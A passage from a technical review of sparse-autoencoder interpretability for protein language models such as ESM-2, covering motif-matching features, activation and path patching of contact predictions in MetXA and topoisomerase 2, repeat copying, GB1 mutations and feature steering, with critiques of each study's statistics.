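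The softmin gives most of the weight to the smallest of the three differences, so each residue needs to resemble only one of the next three. Hou and colleagues applied this to the last layer of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder for comparison. Both had about 46 active features per residue.

They then took 270 ELM motifs with at least 20 residues in verified regions. For every motif and feature, they measured how well the feature's activation separated residues inside the motif from those outside it. The best MotifAE feature for each motif had a median AUROC of 0.88 across motifs, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary autoencoder. For 114 motifs, the best feature scored above 0.9.

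Some of this success could come from choosing the best of 40,960 features. With 20 residues inside the motif and many outside, a meaningless score has an average AUROC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.065. The best of 40,960 independent scores like this would reach about 0.77. This estimate is rough because real features are zero at most residues, which lowers it, and neighbouring residues tend to have similar activations, which raises it. Repeating the search with the motif regions moved to random places would give a proper baseline.

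The same concern applies more strongly to another test in the first version. Hou and colleagues looked for features that mark where two copies of a protein touch, and chose the best feature separately for each protein. The median AUROC was 0.73 overall and 0.82 for interfaces with 5 to 25 residues, but chance would also produce higher scores for smaller interfaces.

The comparison between the two autoencoders is fairer because both had the same number of candidate features. But AUROC favours features that fire across the whole motif. A feature that fires on only one key residue of a seven-residue motif and nowhere else scores 0.57, while one that fires on all seven and nowhere else scores 1. The gain from 0.80 to 0.88 may therefore come partly from wider activation rather than better recognition.

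A feature can also get a high AUROC because the test proteins are related. Feature f13268 scored 0.97 on the motif that the kinase Csk modifies, with its highest activation on the tyrosine that receives the phosphate. But the test covered only 12 proteins, and the motif lies at the tail of kinases in the Src family, so the feature could be recognising that family's tail rather than the motif itself.

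*MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports 146 features that match at least one motif at an AUROC cutoff of 0.9, of which 91 match a single motif and 55 match several. Feature f27416 matches 17 motifs, all at the end of the chain. Its median AUROC is 0.97 over the 25 motifs that occur only at the end of the chain, and it has no predictive power for other motifs. The motifs it matches have different sequences and functions, so someone who aligned a few matching proteins could easily name the feature after one motif and miss that it depends on position.

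### Giving a feature its meaning in advance

In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) try to prevent the mixing of several concepts in one feature, which they call semantic entanglement. During training, they set aside one feature for each listed concept, such as a molecular function, and leave the rest of the autoencoder free.

A linear classifier first learns to predict each concept from ESM-2's internal state, using annotated proteins. The feature for that concept then takes its direction from the classifier:

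$$w_{\text{def}} = e^{r}\, w_{\text{pred}}$$

Here $w_{\text{pred}}$ is the direction the classifier learned, and $r$ is a number that adjusts the feature's scale. The reconstruction loss can change $r$ but not the direction. When the classifier predicts that a concept is present, its feature also receives at least the average activation of the free features, so that the autoencoder uses it. Another loss encodes known relations between concepts, for example that one function is a special case of another.

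ProtSAE's features predicted the annotations with an average AUROC of 0.797 across three sets of protein functions, compared with 0.565 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder and 0.751 for a linear classifier on ESM-2's state. The linear classifier had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than ProtSAE, however (0.522 against 0.487). When Liu and colleagues let the reconstruction loss change the directions as well, reconstruction improved slightly but the AUROC dropped sharply. This suggests that the directions that best reconstruct ESM-2's state differ from those that best separate these concepts.

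ProtSAE replaces existing features with new ones, so it doesn't tell us what an existing feature detects. The labels it trains on can also group different patterns together. The label "ATP binding" covers proteins with P-loops, protein kinases, which have a different loop, and ion pumps, which have another kind of site. A feature trained on that label would have to combine several patterns.

A similar doubt applies to Liu and colleagues' feature for iron ion binding. It is strongly active across a receptor that brings iron into bacteria, which they take as a sign that it matches the biology. But the feature could equally be detecting that receptor family.

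### Separating the groups and moving the motif

When an existing feature's top proteins have different folds, the simplest test is to group them by fold and align each group separately. This needs more than ten proteins, since ten may leave only two or three in a group. If the groups have the same conserved residues at the same distance from the activation peak, a shared motif is the best explanation. If each group has a different pattern, the feature probably responds to more than one thing. If no group has a fixed pattern but the same few amino acids keep recurring, the feature may respond to low-complexity sequence.

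Dividing the sequences by fold doesn't remove relatives within a group. It is better for each group to include several families than one, and it helps to check that the same columns are conserved in all of them.

One can then move the motif. The idea is to take an unrelated protein on which the feature is silent, replace eight of its residues with GAGGVGKS, and run it through the model again. Replacing residues keeps the protein's length the same, which inserting them would not. A shuffled version, such as KGSGGVAG, has the same composition but the wrong residue at all four restricted positions, so it shows whether composition alone is enough. Ideal detectors would give these results:

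| Sequence | Walker A pattern | P-loop domain | ATP or GTP binding | Glycine-rich sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Ras | high | high | high | high |
| Ferritin light chain | high | low | low | low |
| Adenylate kinase | reduced | high | high | high |
| Ion pump with another ATP site | low | low | high | low |
| GAGGVGKS in an unrelated protein | high | low | low | high |
| Shuffled version in the same protein | low | low | low | high |

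The test would need several host proteins and several positions in each, because a foreign segment can change how the model represents the residues around it. If GAGGVGKS has no effect, the feature may still detect P-loops, but only when the strand and helix around them are also present. Moving about 30 residues from H-Ras instead of these eight would test this.

There is some evidence that protein language models can recognise a segment outside its usual protein. In *Automated Protein Motif Localization using Concept Activation Vectors*, Shamail and McWhite (2025) studied 69 known motifs and domains. For each one, they cut windows from proteins with and without it, ran each window through ESMC by itself, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier gave them a direction for scoring new windows. On about 690 proteins, the highest-scoring windows located the motifs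 with an F1 of 0.85, where a window counted as correct if it covered at least half of the motif.

Shamail and McWhite's training differs from the usual check because it includes sequences without the motif, but random windows will rarely include a close imitation such as the one in ferritin. For each protein, they also kept exactly as many windows as it had known motifs, so the test doesn't measure how often the method would report a motif in a protein that has none.

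For feature 3147, one could insert a piece of a leucine-rich repeat and a metal-binding motif separately into the same host sequence. If both activate the feature, changing their residues one at a time can show which ones matter. If the feature detects a shared pattern, its activation would depend on the same residues at the same spacing in both. If activation depends on the leucines in the repeat but only on the cysteines in the metal-binding motif, the feature should have two descriptions, each with its own alignment.

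## From resemblance to mechanism in MetXA, topoisomerase 2 and GB1

Moving a motif into another protein can show what activates a feature, but not whether ESM-2 uses the feature to predict anything. Nainani and colleagues tested whether ESM-2 uses the motif and domain features described earlier by changing the features but not the sequence. They studied its prediction that two distant stretches of a protein touch. Whether ESM-2 makes this prediction can depend on two residues.

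### A contact that appears all at once

The set-up comes from *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, in which Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a protein ESM-2 needs to predict a contact. They took two 11-residue segments that touch in the folded protein, hid everything else, and revealed the residues on the outer side of each segment a few at a time. For two helices of SusD, a starch-binding protein, ESM-2 predicted no contact with 13 neighbouring residues visible beside each segment, but predicted the complete contact with 14.

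Such jumps are common. Among segments more than 100 residues apart whose contact was recovered at all, 64 per cent had a single step that raised the recovery by more than 0.5. For segments 15 residues apart, the figure was 82 per cent.

A jump is convenient because it provides two inputs that are almost identical but lead to opposite predictions. Zhang and colleagues had used the version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters, while the available autoencoders were for the 650-million version. Nainani and colleagues therefore searched the same proteins for ones where the smaller model also jumps, and chose MetXA and topoisomerase 2. They measured contact recovery as

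$$m(X) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R_1}\sum_{j \in R_2} P(\text{contact}_{ij} \mid X)}{\sum_{i \in R_1}\sum_{j \in R_2} P(\text{contact}_{ij} \mid X_{\text{full}})}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two segments, $X$ is the partly hidden sequence and $X_{\text{full}}$ is the complete one. A score of 1 means that the partly hidden sequence gives as much contact probability as the complete sequence.

| | MetXA | Topoisomerase 2 |
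|---|---|---|
| Residues revealed | Ile133, Phe363 | Thr31, Tyr32, Gly271, Glu272 |
| Recovery before | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Recovery after | 0.58 | 0.86 |

Two proteins picked for their sharp jumps are not a random sample. Contacts that come back gradually may depend on other kinds of feature.

### Activation patching

The method for finding the responsible features is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as three forward passes and calls the version used here noising:

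1. Run the model on the input with the extra residues visible (the clean run) and store every feature's activation at every residue.

2. Run it on the input with those residues hidden (the corrupted run) and store the activations again.

3. Run the clean input once more, but give one feature at one residue the value it had in the corrupted run. Let the later layers recompute everything that follows from the change.

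The difference in recovery is the feature's indirect effect at that residue:

$$\text{IE}(a) = m\big(X_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a \leftarrow a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(X_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $a_{\text{patch}}$ is its value from the corrupted run, and $do$ means the researcher sets the value instead of letting the model compute it. A large negative result means the contact depends on this activation.

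Feature 3788 is active two residues before an isoleucine. At residue 131 of MetXA, its activation is 2.76 higher when isoleucine 133 is visible than when it is hidden. Hiding the isoleucine would switch this feature off, but it would also change every other feature that depends on the isoleucine. Patching leaves the isoleucine visible and changes only feature 3788. It also disturbs the model less than removing a feature altogether, which Setlur and colleagues did in their contact experiments, because the replacement value comes from a nearly identical input.

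With 4,096 features, eight layers and about 400 positions, there are some 13 million combinations of a feature and a residue, too many to patch one by one. Nainani and colleagues estimated the indirect effects from gradients instead, using a method called integrated gradients:

$$\text{IE}(a) \approx (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_k}$$

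The $N = 10$ points $a_k$ are evenly spaced between the clean and corrupted values. Averaging over several points matters because recovery changes abruptly, so the slope at the clean end may be almost zero even for an activation that the contact depends on. The estimates only have to rank the pairs, since the next step tests the ranking with real runs.

### How small is the circuit?

They kept the highest-ranked pairs of a feature and a residue, set all the others to their corrupted values, and looked for the smallest number of kept pairs that preserved 70 per cent of the clean recovery. The number was 2,401 for MetXA and 1,801 for topoisomerase 2, or 0.022 and 0.015 per cent of all pairs according to the preprint.

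These percentages make the circuits look smaller than they are. The autoencoder keeps only 64 of 4,096 features at each residue, so at least 98.4 per cent of the pairs are zero in any run, and patching a zero with a zero changes nothing. The circuits make up about 1.4 and 1.0 per cent of the pairs that can be active in one run, which is still a small share.

The circuits are also sufficient only in a limited sense. In the corrupted run of MetXA, more than 100 residues remain visible, and the features outside the circuit keep whatever those residues contribute. The 2,401 pairs can therefore restore the contact in a model that already has most of the information, but this does not show that they could predict it alone. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model predicts the beginning of a protein, uses a stricter test that sets everything outside the proposed circuit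 to zero. However, setting most of a model to zero puts it in a state it never reaches in normal use, so a circuit could fail that test for reasons unrelated to its role.

### What the labelled features contribute

Thousands of pairs are too many to inspect by hand, so Nainani and colleagues also searched one layer at a time for the smallest set of pairs that keeps recovery above the 70 per cent threshold. They then removed the pairs they could label and measured how much recovery dropped.

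The loss needs a suitable scale, because an autoencoder never reproduces the model's state exactly. The remainder, which they call the error term, stays in place during the experiment and can support part of the contact by itself. If $m_0$ is the recovery when every feature in the layer has its corrupted value and only the error term is left, the explainable margin is

$$W = 0.7\,m_{\text{clean}} - m_0$$

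For layer 4 of MetXA, the threshold is 0.40 and $m_0$ is 0.027, so the margin is 0.373. Removing the ten labelled pairs there lowers recovery by 0.132, or 35 per cent of the margin. The results for all the layers they examined were:

| Layer | Margin | Labelled pairs | Loss without them | Share of pairs unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetXA, 4 | 0.373 | 10 of 30 | 35% | 67% |
| MetXA, 8 | 0.145 | 5 of 11 | 47% | 55% |
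| MetXA, 12 | 0.244 | 8 of 50 | 38% | 84% |
| Topoisomerase 2, 4 | 0.27 | 13 of 29 | 19% | 55% |
| Topoisomerase 2, 12 | 0.50 | 5 of 18 | 31% | 72% |
| Topoisomerase 2, 16 | 0.49 | 6 of 25 | 16% | 76% |

This is much better evidence that ESM-2 uses some of the labelled features than an alignment would be. But in every layer, most of the margin depends on something else. Removing all 30 pairs in layer 4 of MetXA would eliminate the whole margin by definition, so the 20 unlabelled pairs must account for the 65 per cent that remains after the labelled ones are removed. In layer 4 of topoisomerase 2, the labelled motif features add only about 0.05 to recovery, roughly the difference between 0.60 and 0.55.

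The percentages also leave out the error term, which can be large. For topoisomerase 2, the error term in layer 8 alone gives a recovery of 0.59, almost exactly the threshold, so the autoencoder's features mostly miss the contact information in that layer. Nainani and colleagues therefore skipped it.

In MetXA, features labelled for domains that the enzyme lacks ("foreign" features) together account for more of the margin than features with the right label. In layer 8, the four foreign pairs account for 38 per cent, or about 9.5 per cent each, and the one correctly labelled pair, for alpha/beta-hydrolase, also accounts for 9.5 per cent. In layer 12, the six foreign pairs average 4.9 per cent and the two hydrolase pairs 3.9. A foreign label evidently doesn't mean that a feature is unimportant, but individual foreign features aren't much more important than correctly labelled ones.

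Topoisomerase 2 shows the opposite pattern. In layer 12, the margin falls by 24.6 per cent for three pairs with the correct HATPase label and by 1.6 per cent for two pairs with foreign labels. Neither result shows whether the labels are right.

### Path patching

Nainani and colleagues propose that the motif features in layer 4 gate the domain features in later layers, meaning that ESM-2 has to find certain short patterns before it can recognise the domain. Patching features separately can't test this, since a motif feature and a domain feature might both affect the contact without affecting each other. They therefore used path patching, which measures the effect that passes from one feature through another:

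1. In a clean run, set the earlier feature to its corrupted value and record the value that the later feature takes as a result.

2. Start a fresh clean run, leave the earlier feature alone, and set only the later feature to the recorded value.

3. Measure the change in contact recovery.

Suppose that patching the isoleucine feature 3788 lowers the hydrolase feature 2112 from 2.3 to 1.8. Setting 2112 to 1.8 in the fresh run then lowers recovery from 0.58 to 0.57. The link has a strength of 0.01, even if 3788 has a much larger total effect through other features. (The numbers are invented.)

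In MetXA, 316 of 1,580 links account for about three-quarters of the total effect. Some of these links connect several motif features, including the one for isoleucine and those labelled FX and YX, to 2112. In topoisomerase 2, 244 of 1,064 links account for the same share, and seven motif features connect to one HATPase feature in layer 16.

These links show that the domain features depend partly on the motif features. "Gating" suggests that a domain feature can't activate unless the motif features are active, but each link here makes only a small contribution, and the strongest of the seven links to the HATPase feature ranks 46th. A more direct test would be to patch all the motif features at once and check whether the domain feature stops activating.

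The effects are also less consistent in direction than the word suggests. The link strengths are absolute values, so a link that hinders the contact counts as much as one that helps it. In topoisomerase 2, seven of the 13 labelled motif features were less active after the extra residues became visible. If those seven help to produce the contact, they do so by becoming less active, whereas one would expect a detector to become more active when it finds its motif.

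It is also unclear whether the labelled features are especially common among the strongest links. In MetXA, about 7 per cent of all possible links between layers would join two labelled pairs, based on the number of labelled pairs in each layer. Of the 316 strongest links, 28 do, or 9 per cent. For topoisomerase 2, the figures are about 10 and 16 per cent. The comparison is rough because the preprint's totals are smaller than the number of possible links, but in MetXA, links between labelled pairs seem only slightly more common among the strongest links than among all possible ones.

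Nainani and colleagues stress that the links are dependencies inside the model under their perturbation method, and that their work does not address biochemical mechanism. The experiment shows that ESM-2 needs isoleucine 133, or its partner at 363, to predict a contact from an incomplete sequence. Isoleucine 133 is never hidden in a cell, and testing whether the real enzyme needs it to fold would require laboratory mutagenesis.

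### Recalling a family or recalling a pair of segments

The results for MetXA fit more than one mechanism, even inside the model, and Zhang and colleagues considered three. ESM-2 might have learned the physics of folding. It might store separate statistics for each protein family and look up the right set. Or it might store many small sets of statistics, one for each pair of interacting segments, and different families could share these sets.

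A natural variant of human myoglobin provides strong evidence that ESMFold does not predict structure from physics. The variant lacks two of the usual helices, so if the rest of the protein kept its shape, water-repelling residues would be exposed where those helices normally sit. ESMFold still predicted almost the same structure as for the corresponding part of complete myoglobin, with an RMSD of 0.81 Å. AlphaFold2, which works from alignments of related proteins, made the same error.

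ESM-2 also seems to have stored the kind of statistics biologists calculate from such alignments. Zhang and colleagues changed each residue of a protein to each of the twenty amino acids and recorded how the model's scores changed at every position. For a protein of length $L$, this gives an array of $L \times 20 \times L \times 20$ numbers, which they call the categorical Jacobian. The array's strongest interactions predicted long-range contacts with a precision of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a standard statistical model fitted to each family's alignment. In the example they show, the two methods assigned very similar weights to particular pairs of amino acids.

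To test whether ESM-2 recognises whole families or looks up pairs of segments, they compared two ways of revealing the hidden residues. Revealing residues next to the segments restored contacts about three times as effectively as revealing the same number at random. They argue that a model that recognised whole families would do about equally well either way, and conclude that ESM-2 looks up pairs of segments.

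Nainani and colleagues' motif-to-domain account sounds more like family lookup, but the two findings may be compatible. If ESM-2 recognises families through short motifs, random unmasking should work poorly simply because scattered residues rarely contain an intact motif. The foreign domain features in MetXA fit segment lookup better, since families can share segments.

One could test this by keeping MetXA's two segments and their visible neighbours, and filling the hidden positions with residues from an unrelated protein. The predicted contact should mostly remain if ESM-2 looks up pairs of segments, but weaken if it has to recognise the protein family, because the new residues would conflict with that family.

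The circuit for MetXA also doesn't show how an active domain feature at residue 181 makes an attention head that carries contact information connect that residue with residue 315. The autoencoder's features describe the state that passes between layers, while ESM-2's contact predictor reads the model's attention. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) recovers contacts from a small selection of attention heads in a single run of the model, whereas the categorical Jacobian needs about 19 runs per residue.

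### Copying from a repeat

A model can also predict a residue by copying it from another part of the same sequence, which requires no information about the protein's family. Many proteins contain two copies of a segment, either identical or with some substitutions. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how ESM-3 and ESMC fill in a hidden residue in one of the two copies.

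Both models were right more than 99 per cent of the time when the copies were identical, and about 79 per cent of the time when they differed by substitutions. They did equally well on sequences of 200 random amino acids in which a segment of 10 to 30 residues occurred twice. Those sequences have no relatives, so the models can't have relied on memorized information about a protein family.

To find the parts responsible, Pomerants and colleagues again compared two inputs. In the second, they replaced every residue of the visible copy with the amino acid that most readily substitutes for it in evolution, which removes the answer but keeps the chemistry similar. They judged a circuit by its faithfulness,

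$$F = \frac{\bar L_{\text{circuit}} - \bar L_{\text{altered}}}{\bar L_{\text{original}} - \bar L_{\text{altered}}}$$

where each $\bar L$ is the average log probability of the correct residue. $\bar L_{\text{original}}$ is for the intact model on the original sequences, $\bar L_{\text{altered}}$ for the altered ones, and $\bar L_{\text{circuit}}$ for original sequences when everything outside the circuit has its value from the altered ones. Roughly 17 per cent of ESM-3's attention heads and MLP blocks reached a faithfulness of 85 per cent on inexact repeats. The decisive parts were a few induction heads, attention heads that look from the hidden residue to the matching position in the other copy and carry the answer back. Other components respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids, which probably helps when the copies differ.

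Copying is unlikely to explain the jump in MetXA, because the model is predicting a contact and the two segments are not known to be repeats. Copying is a greater concern for features such as those on collagen or leucine-rich repeats. If a feature were active on the second copy of any repeated segment, its top proteins would all be repeat proteins. If many of them were related, their windows would also share a motif that did not cause the activation.

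An easy check is to scramble the other copy of the repeat and leave the window around the peak unchanged. A motif detector should stay active, while a feature that depends on the repetition should activate less strongly. An alignment of short windows can't distinguish the two because it leaves out the other copy.

### Removing a tryptophan from GB1

Editing the input is the simplest way to test what a feature reads, and Tsui and colleagues give an example with GB1, a small domain of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. In the unmutated protein, they found two features labelled as tryptophan detectors, L1/249 and L6/1610, and a third labelled "hydrophobic interactions". The third is mainly active on leucine 5 and tryptophan 43, which touch in the folded domain. They then replaced tryptophan 43 with glutamine, a mutation written W43Q. Both tryptophan features went silent and the hydrophobic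 one weakened. (The paper places this last feature in layer 3 in one passage and in layer 6 in another.)

This is good evidence for the two tryptophan features. GB1 has only one tryptophan, and both features stop activating when glutamine replaces it. The mutant differs from the original only at that residue, so shared ancestry can't explain the change, whereas it could in an alignment of related proteins. The test shows only that the features depend on something that tryptophan has and glutamine lacks. Replacing the tryptophan with phenylalanine or tyrosine would show whether any large aromatic residue is enough.

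The W43Q mutation is known to impair GB1. Tsui and colleagues take the silent features as confirmation that the protein has lost a binding site, and the weakened feature as a sign that it has become less stable. Both may be true, but the features don't show either. A feature that detects tryptophan would go silent after the loss of any tryptophan, including one on the surface with no function. The biological explanation comes from earlier experiments on GB1, and the activations would look the same if those experiments had found the mutation harmless.

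The assay measures binding, so the fitness data can't show whether a mutant scores low because it unfolds or because it folds well but no longer fits the antibody.

Other mutations would separate these possibilities. Glutamate 27 also contributes to binding, and replacing it with alanine leaves the tryptophan in place. A feature that represents the binding site should respond to that mutation, while a tryptophan detector should hardly change. To test for stability, one could check whether the hydrophobic feature's activation falls with measured melting temperature across many mutants, after controlling for which amino acid each mutation removes.

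The paper's second mutant, A24W, has an additional tryptophan at position 24 and binds better than the original. If L1/249 detects tryptophan, it should now be active at two positions, which one can check without any biology. Tsui and colleagues point instead to a new feature, L6/3029, which they label as active on inward-facing hydrophobic residues. They suggest that the added tryptophan packs into the core and makes the protein more stable.

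This is weaker evidence than the silent tryptophan features. For mutants, ProtoMech's display adds the five features in each layer that change most, so almost any mutation will produce some new or altered features in the display. With TopK, a feature can also appear by rising from 17th to 16th place at a residue. L6/3029 would support the explanation only if it also appeared in other stabilising mutants and stayed absent when a tryptophan was added somewhere harmless.

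### Turning features up

Steering works in the opposite direction, by raising a feature's activation and checking whether the model then generates the pattern that the feature's label describes. This is a demanding test of whether the feature affects the output, and well-labelled features often fail it.

The first results on zinc fingers were encouraging. The common type of zinc finger is a small unit in which two cysteines and two histidines hold a zinc ion. In *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025) started from random sequences and used the smallest ESM-2 model, raising features that were active on annotated zinc fingers. They changed each activation $z$ to $az + b$, let the model rewrite the sequence 100 times, and kept the version in which the feature was most active. Raising two features together gave 24 zinc-finger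 matches from 180 sequences, compared with three for the best single feature and none for the unmodified model or randomly chosen features.

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, tried something similar with a different autoencoder for the same model. For each of four structures, they chose the feature that best matched the Swiss-Prot label and fixed it at values from 1 (the highest it reaches in real proteins) to 5 or 8. Half of the runs included a correction that pulls the altered state back towards states that ESM-2 normally produces.

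Their zinc-finger feature had the highest F1 of the four, 0.907, but none of the 1,600 sequences (100 for each of eight settings in two versions of the method) contained a complete zinc finger. At the success rate that Villegas Garcia and Ansuini found for a single feature, about 27 would have. A good label clearly didn't ensure control, though the two results don't contradict each other because the studies used different features and criteria.

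Only helices improved consistently. Without the correction, the share of residues in helices rose from 54 to 73 per cent at the lowest setting. Coiled coils seemed to improve too, but Hinjos and Urcelay found that the program was counting long single helices as coiled coils. They explain that raising a feature at every position changes which amino acids the model is likely to produce, and a suitable mixture is enough to favour a helix. A zinc finger needs particular residues at particular distances apart, which raising the feature uniformly can't arrange. The steered sequences did gain histidines, which made them slightly closer matches to zinc fingers in a lenient search, but that search already found a partial match in 65 per cent of the sequences without steering.

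The same problem occurs in models of antibodies. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, found that TopK autoencoders gave biologically meaningful features, but that a high correlation between a feature and a concept did not guarantee that the feature could control what the model generated. Ordered autoencoders, which arrange their features in a hierarchy, identified steerable features more reliably, but their activation patterns were harder to interpret.

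*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), which studies models of ordinary text, offers an explanation. It distinguishes input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect the next word. One feature responded strongly to words like "primary", but raising it far enough only made the model repeat "school". Aligning top-activating sequences selects for input features. For a protein model, one could also raise each feature slightly and record which amino acids become more probable, and where. If raising a zinc-finger feature makes histidine more probable at every position, steering with it will produce histidines.

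Steering can also succeed without supporting a feature's label. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, raised the activations of the features that best predicted fitness from 24 measured variants, regardless of what those features detected. In one GB1 data set, every combination of mutations at four positions had been measured experimentally, so each design had a real score. The best steered design scored 3.89, against 1.69 for the best from ESM-2 without the autoencoder, but the best randomly mutated design scored 3.61. The averages differed more clearly, at 0.67 for steering and 0.33 for random mutation, though scores varied widely in both groups. In the other data sets, and in the steering experiments with ProtoMech, a trained network estimated the scores. A gain there shows that the features help to predict function,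 but the features were chosen without using their labels.

A failed steering attempt would be more informative if researchers also ran the generated sequence through the unmodified model. If Hinjos and Urcelay's zinc-finger feature is strongly active on generated sequences that lack a zinc finger, its label is too narrow, despite the F1 of 0.907 on natural proteins. If the feature is barely active on them, the label may be right, and the feature gives too little control over what ESM-2 generates.
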